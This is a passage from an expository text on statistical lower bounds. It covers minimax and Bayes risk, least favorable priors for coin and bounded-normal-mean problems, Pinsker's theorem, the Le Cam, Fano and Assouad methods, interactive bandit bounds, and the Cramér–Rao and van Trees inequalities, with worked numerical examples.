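With a hundred flips, the minimax rule's worst-case risk is 17 percent lower than the raw proportion's, but its risk is higher on sufficiently biased coins. When θ is 0.05, the minimax rule's risk is still 0.0021, while the raw proportion's is 0.0005. With ten thousand flips, the minimax rule's worst-case risk is only 2 percent lower, and it does better only on coins that are close to fair.

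Some other priors are just as unfavorable. Hoff shows that the posterior mean depends only on the prior averages of θ, θ², up to θ^(n + 1), so any prior with the same averages gives the same rule. For a single flip, the least favorable Beta prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which has mean 1/2 and variance 1/8. A machine that makes only two kinds of coin in equal numbers, with θ = 0.146 and θ = 0.854, gives a prior with the same mean and variance. The Bayes risk under this prior is 1/16, which is also the minimax risk.

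The answer also depends heavily on the loss. If we divide the squared error by θ(1 − θ), an error at θ = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as the same error at θ = 1/2. The raw proportion then has a constant risk of 1/n and is the Bayes rule for the uniform prior, so it is minimax.

The difference between two minimax estimates need not be a minimax estimate of the difference. Suppose we flip two coins 100 times each and want to estimate the difference between their probabilities of heads. Subtracting the two separate minimax estimates gives a worst-case risk of 0.0083, which is higher than the 0.0050 from subtracting the raw proportions. The separate estimates both shrink toward 1/2, and when one coin always lands heads and the other always tails, their errors add up. The minimax rule for the difference multiplies the raw difference by 0.934, and its worst-case risk is 0.0044. Hoff proves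 this with a prior that includes only pairs of coins whose probabilities of heads sum to 1, because the rule's risk is highest on exactly those pairs.

The coin result extends to any measurement between 0 and 1, such as a test score. For a given mean, scores vary most when every score is either 0 or 1, as with coin flips. The coin rule, applied to the total score, therefore has its worst case when all scores are 0 or 1, and it is minimax over all distributions of scores between 0 and 1.

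### A Gaussian mean with no worst prior

Suppose θ has d coordinates, and each of n measurements adds independent normal noise of variance 1 to every coordinate. The loss is the sum of the squared errors. The sample average has a risk of d/n at every θ, so the minimax risk is at most d/n. For a lower bound, Balakrishnan (2019), in *Intermediate Statistics*, gives each coordinate an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance c². The Bayes risk is

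d / ( n + 1/c² ).

For one coordinate and four measurements, the Bayes risk is 0.2 when c = 1, 0.243 when c = 3, and 0.2494 when c = 10. It approaches 0.25 as c grows. In general the limit is d/n, so no estimator can have a worst-case risk below d/n. The sample average attains this bound, so the minimax risk is d/n.

The sample average has an average error of d/n. Because it is unbiased, this error is always above the Bayes risk of a proper prior, meaning one whose total probability is 1. There is therefore no least favorable prior, but there is a least favorable sequence of ever wider priors, and Hoff proves that such a sequence is enough to show that a rule is minimax. Being minimax is a weak recommendation for the sample average, since with three or more coordinates other rules, such as the James–Stein estimator, have lower risk at every θ.

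If the noise variance is also unknown and could be any size, every estimator has infinite worst-case risk, so every estimator is minimax and the criterion is no help in choosing one. Dividing the squared error by the noise variance makes the criterion useful again, and the sample average is still minimax.

Partial knowledge of θ doesn't always lower the worst-case risk. For example, a person's weight cannot be negative, so replacing negative readings with zero lowers the risk at every possible weight. But the minimax risk stays the same, because the restriction barely helps when the weight is far above zero. To lower the minimax risk, we need an upper limit on the weight as well as a lower one.

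### A mean in a short interval

Now suppose we take one reading X with normal noise of variance 1, and know that θ lies between −m and m. Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that if this interval is about two standard deviations wide or less, the least favorable prior puts half its weight on each endpoint. Under that prior, the odds of m against −m after seeing X are e^(2mX), so the posterior mean is

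m tanh(mX).

This curve rises from −m to m as X increases. The raw reading has a risk of 1. Dou and van Eeden (2009) find in *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean* that using the limits reduces the worst-case risk to about 0.45 when m = 1 and about 0.20 when m = 0.5.

The exact threshold is the value of m at which the rule's risk at the center equals its risk at the endpoints. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) gives it as m = 1.0567, an interval width of 2.11 standard deviations. When the interval is short, one reading gives little information about θ, so the opponent does best by putting all the prior's weight on the two endpoints. When the interval is longer, a reading makes it too easy to tell which endpoint is true, and the rule does badly in the middle, where the prior has no weight. The opponent then gains by moving some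 weight inward. For m between 1.4 and 1.6, Casella and Strawderman's least favorable prior has three points, at the two ends and the center.

The least favorable prior puts its weight on finitely many points, however long the interval from −m to m is. All of that weight must lie where the Bayes rule's risk is highest. With normal noise, the risk is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Unless such a function is constant, it reaches its maximum at only finitely many points in a bounded interval. The risk isn't constant, because the rule's guesses never leave the interval and are therefore enormously wrong when θ is far outside it. According to *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022), Peter Kempthorne proved a general version of this result in 1987. *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures*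 (2026) shows that the number of points grows faster than in proportion to m. Knowing the limits helps less as m grows. By a formula of Peter Bickel's, the minimax risk for large m is about 1 − π²/m², so limits ten standard deviations either side of zero reduce it by only about 10 percent.

### Bracketing the minimax risk

For most values of m, nobody has a formula for the minimax risk, but the Bayes risk of any finite prior is a lower bound, and the maximum risk of that prior's posterior mean is an upper bound. For m = 1.5, the two-endpoint prior has a Bayes risk of 0.444, but its posterior mean has a risk of 1.22 at the center, which is higher than the risk of using the raw reading. Moving 34.1 percent of the weight to the center, as Dou and van Eeden do, gives a Bayes risk of 0.555 and a maximum risk of 0.576, so the minimax risk lies between those values.

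Yang and Wu (2026) automate this process in *Exact Global Minimax Risk near Nonidentification*. They start with a prior on the two ends and the middle, and find the weights that give the highest Bayes risk. They then find the θ at which the posterior mean has the highest risk, add that value to the prior, and repeat until the bracket is narrow enough. A computer can test only a grid of values, so they also prove a limit on how fast the risk can change between grid points.

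Yang and Wu need this number because it appears in the large-sample error of harder problems. One such problem is estimating the effect of a variable on a yes-or-no outcome when the variable is observed with noise and neither its own variance nor the noise variance is known. The worst-case squared error then shrinks only as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data. In one simulation, their estimator's error was above the large-sample prediction. The Bayes risk they calculated for a two-point prior was 21 percent above the prediction even with a billion observations, so a better algorithm could not have brought the error down to the prediction.

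In *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026) search for the worst prior by simulation. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on a grid of values of θ. At each step it computes the posterior mean, simulates one reading at every grid point, and increases each point's weight according to the squared error there. The final prior is the average of the priors from all steps. They prove that this prior's Bayes risk is very likely to be close to the minimax risk if there are enough steps and the grid is fine enough.

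The best rule that multiplies the reading by a constant has a worst-case risk of m²/(1 + m²). Earlier researchers proved that this is at most 25 percent above the minimax risk, so no rule can improve on it by more than 20 percent. For m between 1 and 4, the algorithm's rules have worst-case risks 6 to 18 percent lower than this rule's. The improvement is largest at m = 1.6, where computing the rule takes 45 seconds on a personal computer, while m = 3 takes about two hours. Because the simple rule already does so well, the extra computation is worthwhile mainly when a few percent matters.

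### Pinsker's theorem

With infinitely many parameters, the advantage of complicated rules can disappear altogether. Suppose the unknown is a smooth curve, which we describe by an infinite list of coefficients x₁, x₂, and so on, for waves of increasing frequency. We observe each coefficient with independent normal noise of variance σ². Smoothness means that the high-frequency coefficients are small, which we can express by requiring that

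Σ (x_k/μ_k)² ≤ 1,

where the numbers μ_k decrease to zero. The curves that satisfy this form an ellipsoid, and μ_k is its half-width in direction k.

The best linear rule multiplies observation k by 1 − ε/μ_k if μ_k is above a cutoff ε, and otherwise replaces it with zero. The cutoff depends on the noise and the shape of the ellipsoid. The worst-case risk of this rule is σ² times the sum of the multipliers, so the sum acts as the effective number of parameters.

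Mark Pinsker proved in 1980 that as the noise tends to zero, the ratio of this risk to the minimax risk over all rules tends to 1. The lower bound again comes from a prior, which gives each coefficient above the cutoff an independent normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²(μ_k/ε − 1). The posterior mean then has exactly the multipliers of the best linear rule, and the sum in the smoothness condition averages 1 under the prior. As the noise falls, more coefficients pass the cutoff and their random variations average out. A slightly narrower version of the prior therefore puts almost all its weight inside the ellipsoid, and its Bayes risk is almost the same. No such averaging occurs with a single bounded mean, so the risk of the best linear rule can remain well above the minimax risk.

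*Metric Entropy and Minimax Risk of Ellipsoids* (Allard, 2025) gives an explicit bound on the relative difference between the linear and overall minimax risks at every noise level. For curves on an interval with s derivatives, Pinsker's minimax risk is proportional to σ^(4s/(2s + 1)). If σ² falls as one over the sample size, halving the risk for curves with one derivative takes about 2.8 times as much data, while with a fixed number of parameters it takes twice as much. Allard extends the result to functions on any bounded open region of any finite dimension. For regions with three or more dimensions and a reasonably regular boundary, he also finds the next term in the formula, which makes it more accurate when the noise is not very small.

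### Do worst cases matter?

The minimax risk can be much larger than the Bayes risk under a particular prior, because the worst value of θ may hardly ever occur. For the bounded mean with m = 1, the minimax risk is 0.45, but the Bayes risk is at most 0.25 if θ is uniform on the interval. The difference is smaller for a coin flipped a hundred times, where the minimax risk is 0.00207 and the Bayes risk under the uniform prior is 0.00163.

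Chen and colleagues conclude that when we have a realistic prior, its Bayes risk measures difficulty better than the worst-case risk does. Under a continuous prior, a few unusual values of θ can't produce a high Bayes risk, because their total probability is zero. Earlier researchers had proved minimax bounds for sparse regression, where an outcome depends on only a few of many possible variables, by using artificial priors on finite sets of specially chosen parameters. Any continuous prior gives those sets probability zero. Chen and colleagues instead use a natural prior that gives the relevant variables random effects of adjustable size. At one setting of that size, their lower bound on the Bayes risk matches the minimax bounds, which shows that the high worst-case error doesn't depend on a few unusual parameters. At other settings, their bound is lower.

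Smoothed analysis is a compromise in which an opponent picks the parameter and random noise then shifts it slightly. The noise rules out difficulties that depend on an exact coincidence. One application is finding the centers of several overlapping Gaussian clusters from unlabeled points. A fast algorithm for this had required that no center be a weighted sum of the others, and the small random shifts remove that requirement. These shifts also define a prior around the opponent's choice, and the Bayes risk under that prior implies that no algorithm's error can fall at a faster rate than this one's.

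The case for the Bayes risk depends on knowing which prior is realistic. Balakrishnan describes the choice as between a subjective standard and a pessimistic one. Someone who uses the uniform prior for the bounded mean and reports an average error of at most 0.25 is assuming that θ is not concentrated near the ends of its range. If θ is concentrated there, the error can be much higher, and only the minimax rule guarantees an error of at most 0.45.

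## How does the difficulty of telling hypotheses apart set a floor?

Most of the exact Bayes risks so far came from coins and normal measurements, where the posterior has a simple formula, but few problems have one. Suppose a researcher wants to know which 10 of 1,000 possible variables affect an outcome. The posterior assigns a probability to each of about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of variables, and the Bayes risk averages over every possible dataset. Chen and colleagues note that in general the Bayes risk has no closed formula and the Bayes estimator is hard to compute.

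Often we only need a lower bound on the estimation error, and we can get one from the easier problem of choosing among a list of hypotheses. An accurate estimate of θ would show which hypothesis on the list is true, so if no test can reliably pick the true one, no estimator can be accurate.

### Two hypotheses

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. The event that attains it consists of all outcomes to which P gives more probability than Q, so the distance equals 1 minus the overlap:

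TV(P, Q) = 1 − Σ min( P(x), Q(x) ).

The overlap between P and Q determines how often the best guess is wrong. If P and Q are equally likely to be the source of the data, the best guess is whichever gives the observed x the higher probability, and it is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. For the drawer with two coins, which land heads 3/4 and 1/4 of the time, TV is 1/2 after one flip, so the error rate is 1/4. After ten flips, TV is 0.90 and the error rate is 4.9 percent.

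Lucien Le Cam's two-point method turns this into a bound on estimation. Let θ be equally likely to be θ₀ or θ₁, which are δ apart, and let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities they give to the data x. The posterior probability of θ₁ is w = p₁/(p₀ + p₁), and the posterior variance is δ²w(1 − w). Dataset x has probability (p₀ + p₁)/2, so the average posterior variance is

(δ²/2) Σ p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁).

The larger of p₀ and p₁ is at least half their sum, so each fraction is at least half the smaller one. Therefore

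Bayes risk ≥ (δ²/4)(1 − TV).

This is also a lower bound on the minimax risk of any problem in which θ₀ and θ₁ are both possible. Wu (2020), in *Information-theoretic methods for high-dimensional statistics*, notes that the constant 1/4 cannot be improved. If the two distributions are identical, the best guess is the midpoint, whose squared error is exactly δ²/4.

A cruder proof also works for other losses. We can turn any estimator into a test by choosing the hypothesis nearer to the estimate. Whenever the test is wrong, the estimate is off by at least δ/2. For squared error, this proof gives only δ²/8 instead of δ²/4, because it leaves out the estimator's error when the test is right.

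### The best spacing

Suppose we take n readings of an unknown mean, each with normal noise of variance 1. The bound depends on the spacing δ, which we can choose.

| Spacing δ | Error rate of the best test | Lower bound on squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 31% | 0.15/n |
| 2/√n | 16% | 0.32/n |
| 2.4/√n | 12% | 0.33/n |
| 4/√n | 2.3% | 0.18/n |
| 6/√n | 0.1% | 0.02/n |

As the two values move farther apart, mistaking one for the other causes a larger error but happens less often, so the bound is highest at an intermediate spacing of about 2.4/√n. There it equals a third of the minimax risk, which is 1/n, so the two-point bound has the right rate but too small a constant. Part of the gap comes from the inequality in the derivation, since the exact Bayes risk for two values 2/√n apart is 0.45/n, as it was for the bounded mean with m = 1.

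The rate differs in other models. Suppose a bus runs every θ minutes, so that a passenger who arrives at random waits anywhere from 0 to θ minutes, and θ is either 10 or 10 + 20/n. After n waits, only a wait of more than 10 minutes could settle which value is correct. Under the larger θ, the probability that all n waits are 10 minutes or less is at least e⁻², or 13.5 percent. The overlap is therefore at least 0.135, and the bound is 13.5/n² square minutes. Ten times as much data lowers the bound by a factor of 100, not 10. Estimating θ by a suitable multiple of the longest wait achieves this rate.

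### Many hypotheses

Two-way tests miss the difficulty of searching a long list. Suppose a parcel is in one of 1,024 lockers, each equally likely, and someone has a clue. Fano's inequality, from information theory, gives a lower bound on the probability of choosing the wrong one of N equally likely hypotheses:

error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log N,

where I is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the data. In bits, log 2 is 1 and log 1,024 is 10. If the clue carries 3 bits, anyone who uses it will be wrong at least 60 percent of the time.

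To prove this, imagine giving the learner a clue about a different parcel, whose locker someone drew independently. Such a clue is useless, so any rule now picks the right locker with probability exactly 1/N. With the real clue, let e be the probability of an error. The KL divergence between the real situation and the imagined one, taken over lockers and clues jointly, is the mutual information I. Now record only whether the guess was right. Discarding detail cannot increase a KL divergence, which is another form of the data-processing inequality, so

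I ≥ (1 − e) log[ (1 − e)/(1/N) ] + e log[ e/(1 − 1/N) ].

The right side is at least (1 − e) log N − log 2, because the uncertainty about a right-or-wrong outcome never exceeds log 2. Rearranging gives Fano's inequality.

The error can be much higher than the bound, depending on the kind of clue. A clue that narrows the search to 128 lockers carries 3 bits, and the guess is still wrong 99 percent of the time. A clue that identifies the locker with probability 0.3 and otherwise reveals nothing also carries 3 bits, and the guess is wrong 70 percent of the time. The lowest possible error rate with 3 bits, 60.3 percent, comes from a witness who names the right locker 39.7 percent of the time and otherwise names a wrong one at random.

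Suppose one of 1,024 channels contains a signal 2.35 standard errors high, and the rest contain only noise. If only two channels were possible, the best test would be wrong about 5 percent of the time. With all 1,024 possible, the mutual information is at most the average divergence of the data from any fixed distribution. The divergence from pure noise is 2.35²/2 nats, or 4 bits, so by Fano's inequality the error rate is at least 50 percent. The best rule picks the channel with the highest reading, and it is wrong about 80 percent of the time.

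### Adding up many small tests

Suppose θ has p coordinates and the loss is the sum of their squared errors. The minimax risk for n normal readings is p/n. Wu shows that the two-point bound stays at 0.33/n no matter how large p is, because two points always lie on a line, so the other directions add nothing to the bound. With 100 coordinates, the bound is about 300 times lower than the minimax risk.

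Assouad's lemma fixes this by using the 2ᵖ corners of a cube with sides of length δ. Under the prior, each coordinate independently takes one of two values. To bound the error in one coordinate, tell the learner all the others. This extra information cannot raise the floor, and it leaves a choice between two neighboring corners. Adding the two-point bounds for all p coordinates gives

Bayes risk ≥ p(δ²/4)(1 − V),

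where V is the largest total variation distance between neighboring corners. For the normal readings, the best spacing is again 2.4/√n and the bound is 0.33p/n. It now grows with the dimension as it should, though the constant is still a third of the true one.

The lemma requires a loss that adds up over coordinates, so it doesn't apply when the loss is the largest error in any coordinate, but Fano's inequality does. In the channel example, an estimate with every coordinate within half the signal's height of the truth would identify the channel. Since identification fails at least half the time, the expected largest error is at least a quarter of the signal's height of 2.35 standard errors, or 0.59 standard errors. The same argument for p coordinates gives a bound that grows as √(log p), which is the correct rate according to Wu.

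Information bounds don't always lose a constant factor. Wu gives a second argument for the normal mean that uses no tests. If the prior is normal with variance S, an estimate with mean squared error R must carry at least ½ log(S/R) nats of information about θ. It can't carry more than the data do, and the data carry ½ log(1 + nS) nats. Hence R is at least S/(1 + nS), which is the exact Bayes risk. The bound is tight here because both amounts of information have exact formulas, which is unusual.

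### Any prior and any loss

These testing arguments all use artificial priors, but Chen and colleagues extend Fano's inequality to every prior. Suppose that each guess is either right or wrong, and let b be the highest probability of being right that anyone can achieve without data. Then

error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log(1/b).

When the N hypotheses are equally likely, b is 1/N and this is the original inequality. The proof is nearly the same, except that a learner with useless data is right with probability at most b instead of exactly 1/N.

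A guess can also count as right when it is close enough to the true parameter. For the coin with a uniform prior, suppose a guess is right if it is within 0.01 of θ. Without data, the chance of a right guess is at most 0.02. Ten flips carry 1.23 bits of information about θ, so the inequality implies that any rule fails at least 60 percent of the time. The best rule actually fails about 91 percent of the time.

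With only two hypotheses, Fano's original inequality gives no useful bound, because log N equals log 2. Chen and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version that replaces log 2 with log(1 + R₀), where R₀ = 1 − b is the error rate without data. For the two coins in the drawer, where one flip carries 0.19 bits, this version shows that the error rate must be at least 22.6 percent, close to the true 25 percent.

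For a general loss, choose a threshold t and count every loss of t or more as a failure. If failure has probability at least 1/2, the expected loss is at least t/2. With I in nats, Chen and colleagues show that this happens whenever

the largest prior probability of { θ : L(θ, a) < t }, over all guesses a, is less than ¼ e^(−2I).

The set in braces is the "small ball" around the guess a. To be within t of the truth half the time, a learner needs either a ball with substantial prior probability or data informative enough to make up for a low prior probability.

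The loss affects only the balls, and the data affect only the information I. A statistician who switches from absolute to squared error therefore has to recompute only the balls, and one who switches to a noisier instrument has to recompute only I.

This generality makes the bound loose in some problems. If half the coins from a machine are almost exactly fair, a tiny ball around 1/2 has half the prior probability, so the bound is close to zero. Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by assuming the learner is told which group the coin belongs to. The floor for the whole population is at least half the floor for the coins that are not nearly fair, and the small-ball bound may work well on those.

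### Other measures of distance

KL divergence and total variation distance both belong to a family called f-divergences:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) f( P(x)/Q(x) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. KL divergence uses f(t) = t log t, total variation distance uses |t − 1|/2, and the chi-squared divergence uses t² − 1. Discarding detail cannot increase any f-divergence, so the proof of Fano's inequality works for all of them. With total variation distance and two hypotheses, it gives Le Cam's bound.

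The choice can affect the rate as well as the constant. For n flips of a coin from the uniform machine, the mutual information grows as half the logarithm of n. The factor e^(−2I) therefore falls as 1/n, and so does the small-ball bound on the absolute error. But the true error falls only as 1/√n. Vandenbroucque, Esposito and Gastpar (2022), in *Lower-bounds on the Bayesian Risk in Estimation Procedures via f-Divergences*, use the chi-squared divergence instead and prove that the average absolute error is at least

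7 / ( 72√(πn) ),

which has the right rate. With ten flips this is 0.017, compared with 0.011 from the mutual-information version and a true floor of about 0.09.

*Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, compares more measures. In every example they tried, the highest bound came from a variant of the "hockey-stick" divergence, with f(t) = max(0, βt − γ) for adjustable β and γ. This function is zero when the probability ratio t is below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Its drawback is that for the coin it has no closed formula, so they compute it numerically.

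They also strengthen the bounds for data that someone has deliberately blurred to protect privacy. The ordinary data processing inequality shows only that blurring cannot add information. For many kinds of noise, a stronger inequality shows that blurring removes at least a fixed fraction of the information. The clerk who records a flip wrongly a quarter of the time passes on at most a quarter of the information. For one flip from the uniform machine, the amount drops from 0.28 bits to 0.06.

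### Finding the variables that matter

Chen and colleagues' bound for sparse regression depends on the size of the relevant effects. Suppose we have n observations with noise variance σ², and k of d candidate variables affect the outcome. Under their prior, every set of k variables is equally likely to be the relevant one, and each relevant effect is normal with mean zero and variance τ². They assume that d is larger than k³ and that no small group of variables is nearly redundant.

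Up to constant factors, the lower bound on the total squared error of the estimated effects is as follows.

| Typical squared effect τ² | Lower bound on the floor | Rule that comes close |
|---|---|---|
| Below about σ² log(d/k)/n | kτ² | Guess zero for every effect |
| About σ² log(d/k)/n | kσ² log(d/k)/n | Guess zero for every effect |
| Very large | kσ²/n | Find the relevant variables, then fit only those |

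When the effects are small, the data cannot show which variables matter, and guessing zero for every effect is about as good as any other rule. When they are very large, the relevant variables are obvious, and the error is about what it would be if those variables were known in advance. Effects in between cause the most error because they are big enough to matter but too small to find, like the signal in the 1,024 channels. At that size, the bound matches the minimax rate, so the prior is least favorable up to a constant factor. With 10 relevant variables out of 10,000, the factor log(d/k) is 6.9.

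The bounds also cover estimators that give nonzero effects to all d variables, so abandoning sparsity in the estimate does not help.

### Learning a whole distribution

Sometimes the unknown is an entire distribution, such as the distribution of photographs an image generator learns from. If the only assumption is that the density is smooth, the worst-case error falls as a power of n, with an exponent that shrinks as the dimension grows. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (Goyal and Póczos, 2026) works out the case of a 19-dimensional distribution with two derivatives, where 19 is a low estimate of the effective dimension of a standard image collection. The total variation error falls as n^(−2/23), so reducing it tenfold takes more than 10¹¹ times as much data.

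They argue that real distributions fall into clusters, and that worst-case proofs rely on huge numbers of slightly different densities that would rarely occur. To express this, they call a prior k-sparse if there is a constant c such that, for every set A of distributions and every fraction ε, some subset of A has at least a fraction ε of A's probability and a diameter of at most c ε^(1/k) times A's diameter. For points spread evenly along a line, half the length contains half the probability, so k is 1. In a square, a smaller square with half the side contains only a quarter, so k is 2. Any prior on normal distributions with known variances and d unknown means is d-sparse if the distance between two distributions is the distance between their means.

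For the hardest k-sparse prior, Goyal and Póczos prove that the expected total variation error is at least of order

√(k/n),

whatever the dimension of the data. They obtain the same rate for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Their hard case is a die with about k sides and unknown probabilities. Other k-sparse priors can have much lower floors. A prior that puts all its weight on one distribution is k-sparse for every k, and its floor is zero.

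They also show that some estimator achieves an error of order √(k log n / n), provided that the ratio of any two possible densities is bounded. At this rate, ignoring the logarithm, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data. The dimension may still affect the error through k, which can equal or exceed the dimension.

The result depends on the learner knowing the prior exactly, and nobody has measured k for photographs. The evidence that sparse priors are realistic is indirect. Goyal and Póczos cite experiments in which a common error score for image generators fell roughly as n^(−0.54), close to the predicted n^(−0.5). They also cite experiments on small images in which a different loss fell more slowly, roughly as n^(−0.3), toward a limit above zero.

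### When the learner chooses the data

In all these problems, the learner has no influence over the data. But a doctor assigning treatments or a gambler choosing slot machines uses earlier results to decide what to observe next. This makes Fano's inequality harder to apply, because the amount of information depends on the learner's strategy. For example, a gambler who concentrates on promising machines learns more about them than one who plays all machines equally.

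Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, handle this with "ghost data", which come from a reference world that doesn't depend on the true parameter. They run the learner's strategy in the reference world and find the probability ρ that its result would happen to count as a success for a parameter drawn from the prior. If the strategy's record of choices and observations has nearly the same distribution in the real world, its real success rate cannot be much higher than ρ. In terms of total variation distance,

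success rate ≤ ρ + average TV between the real and reference records.

The theorem also holds for other f-divergences, and it includes the bounds of Le Cam, Fano and Assouad as special cases.

Suppose 99 slot machines pay out half the time and one, chosen at random, pays out 60 percent of the time. A gambler has T plays in which to find it. In the reference world, all 100 machines pay out half the time. Nothing there points to the special machine, so under any strategy it gets an average of T/100 plays, and the gambler names it with probability 1/100. Each play on it adds 0.0204 nats to the divergence between the two worlds, while plays on other machines add nothing. The average divergence is therefore 0.000204T nats. Since the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, the gambler's success rate is at most

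0.01 + 0.0101√T.

No strategy can find the machine half the time with fewer than about 2,350 plays, however cleverly it adapts.

Before this work, the most general bounds for such problems used the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021. It measures how large a learner's loss can be when the true model is hard to distinguish from a reference model. The lower bounds based on it generalize the two-point method and have the same weakness in high dimensions. An example is a linear bandit, where each option's expected reward is a linear function of d known features. Getting within ε of the best option takes on the order of d²/ε² rounds, but the older bound gives only d/ε², which is too low by a factor of about 100 when there are 100 features.

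Chen, Foster and colleagues add a quantity called the fractional covering number. Suppose someone picks an option at random without any data, setting the probabilities so that the chance of a nearly optimal pick is as high as possible under the worst-case model. The fractional covering number is 1 divided by that chance. It is 100 for the 100 slot machines if only the special machine counts as nearly optimal. The researchers use it to close the remaining gap, up to polynomial factors, for problems in which any mixture of possible models is also a possible model.

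A bandit problem can be solved in finitely many rounds exactly when the same fractional covering number is finite at every tolerance. This number gives only loose bounds on how many rounds are needed. The lower bound grows with its logarithm and the upper bound with the number itself, so the two can be exponentially far apart.

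## How do Fisher information and the prior combine into a floor?

For a normal mean, the two-point bound had the right rate but was only a third of the true minimax risk. A bound that compares every value of θ with nearby values can recover the missing factor. It uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes when θ changes slightly.

### Fisher information

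Let p(x|θ) be the probability of data x at θ. The score is the derivative of log p(x|θ) with respect to θ, or the proportional change in the probability of x per unit change in θ. Probabilities always sum to 1, so a small change in θ raises some and lowers others, and the score averages to zero. Fisher information is the mean square of the score:

I(θ) = E[ ( ∂ log p(X|θ) / ∂θ )² ].

For one flip of a coin, the score is 1/θ after heads and −1/(1 − θ) after tails, so the Fisher information is 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ), or

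I(θ) = 1 / ( θ(1 − θ) ).

The Fisher information from one flip is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin with θ = 0.01. It grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1, because a small change in θ is easier to detect when one outcome is rare. *Bayesian estimation for collisional thermometry and time-optimal holonomic quantum computation* (2023) notes the awkward consequence that the amount of information depends on the parameter we are trying to estimate. This problem does not arise for a reading with normal noise of variance σ², whose score is (x − θ)/σ², so its Fisher information is 1/σ² whatever θ is.

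Fisher information adds across independent observations, so n flips have n/(θ(1 − θ)) and n readings have n/σ². In both cases, this is the reciprocal of the variance of the sample mean, as *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) points out. Fisher information also approximates KL divergence for small changes in θ. A change of δ produces a divergence of about Iδ²/2. For the slot machine that paid out 60 percent of the time instead of half, this gives 0.02 nats per play, close to the exact 0.0204.

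### The Cramér–Rao bound

In the 1940s, Harald Cramér and C. R. Rao independently proved that the variance of an unbiased estimator is at least 1/I(θ). For ten flips this bound is θ(1 − θ)/10, which equals the risk of the proportion of heads, so no unbiased estimator has lower risk for any coin.

Biased estimators can have a risk below the Cramér-Rao bound for unbiased ones. For ten flips of a fair coin, the bound is 0.025, but the posterior mean has a risk of 0.0174, and always guessing 1/2 has a risk of zero. Gill and Levit (1995), in *Applications of the van Trees inequality*, find the textbook use of the bound unconvincing, since most estimators in practice are biased and the arguments for preferring unbiased ones are weak. Aras, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *A Family of Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bounds, and Consequences for Log-Concave Priors*, add that an unbiased estimator may not exist.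 For example, ten flips allow no unbiased estimate of θ¹¹, the probability of eleven heads in a row, because the expected value of any estimator based on ten flips is a polynomial in θ of degree at most ten.

There is a version of the bound for biased rules. If b(θ) is the bias, the mean squared error is at least

b(θ)² + (1 + b′(θ))² / I(θ).

For the rule that always guesses 1/2, b′ is −1, so the second term disappears and the bound is zero at θ = 1/2. This version of the bound depends on the estimator's bias, so it does not give a single floor for all estimators.

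### The van Trees inequality

Averaging over a prior removes the need for any condition on bias. Harry Van Trees published the following result in a 1968 textbook on signal detection. For squared error,

Bayes risk ≥ 1 / ( average of I(θ) over the prior + J(π) ),

where

J(π) = ∫ π′(θ)² / π(θ) dθ

is the information in the prior. It is large when the prior density changes steeply. A normal prior with variance τ² has J = 1/τ², and doubling the width of any prior divides J by four. The density must have no jumps and must fall to zero at the ends of its range.

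For a coin with the Beta(5, 5) prior, ten flips have an average Fisher information of 45, and the prior information is 48. These add up to 93, so the Bayes risk is at least 1/93. This bound is slightly below the exact risk of 1/88.

To prove the inequality, take any estimator d and any dataset x, and let g(θ) = p(x|θ)π(θ). Since the prior is zero at the ends of its range, so is g, and integration by parts gives

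∫ (d(x) − θ) g′(θ) dθ = ∫ g(θ) dθ.

Now add up both sides over all datasets. The right side becomes the total probability, which is 1. On the left, write g′ as g times S, where S is the derivative of log g. Then

E[ (d(X) − θ) S ] = 1.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of a product is at most the product of the average squares, so

1 ≤ E[ (d(X) − θ)² ] · E[ S² ].

S is the score of the data plus the slope of the log prior. When we square this sum, the cross term averages to zero, because the score averages to zero at every θ. The other two terms average to the mean Fisher information and J(π). Dividing by E[S²] gives the result.

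The proof doesn't need d to be unbiased, because the term containing d(x) vanishes in the integration by parts. Since d(x) doesn't depend on θ and g is zero at both endpoints, the integral of d(x)g′(θ) over θ is zero.

The bound is exact when the Cauchy–Schwarz step holds with equality, which requires the error d(x) − θ to be proportional to S. For a fixed dataset, S is the slope of the log posterior, which is linear in θ only if the posterior is normal. With a normal prior and normal noise, the posterior is normal with the same variance for every dataset, so the bound equals the floor, 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²). IISc's *Lecture-20* obtains the same formula by shifting θ a finite distance and letting the shift go to zero.

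Ghosh (2024), in *Cramer-Rao Posterior Bounds in the Spirit of van Trees*, applies the argument to a single dataset. The posterior variance is at least the reciprocal of the posterior's information, computed in the same way as J. After seven heads in ten flips under the uniform prior, the bound is 0.0136 and the actual posterior variance is 0.0171.

### A Cramér–Rao bound for a hidden shift

*The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam* (Gassiat and Stoltz, 2024) shows that the van Trees inequality, which many writers describe as a Bayesian analogue of the Cramér–Rao bound, is itself a Cramér–Rao bound for a different parameter.

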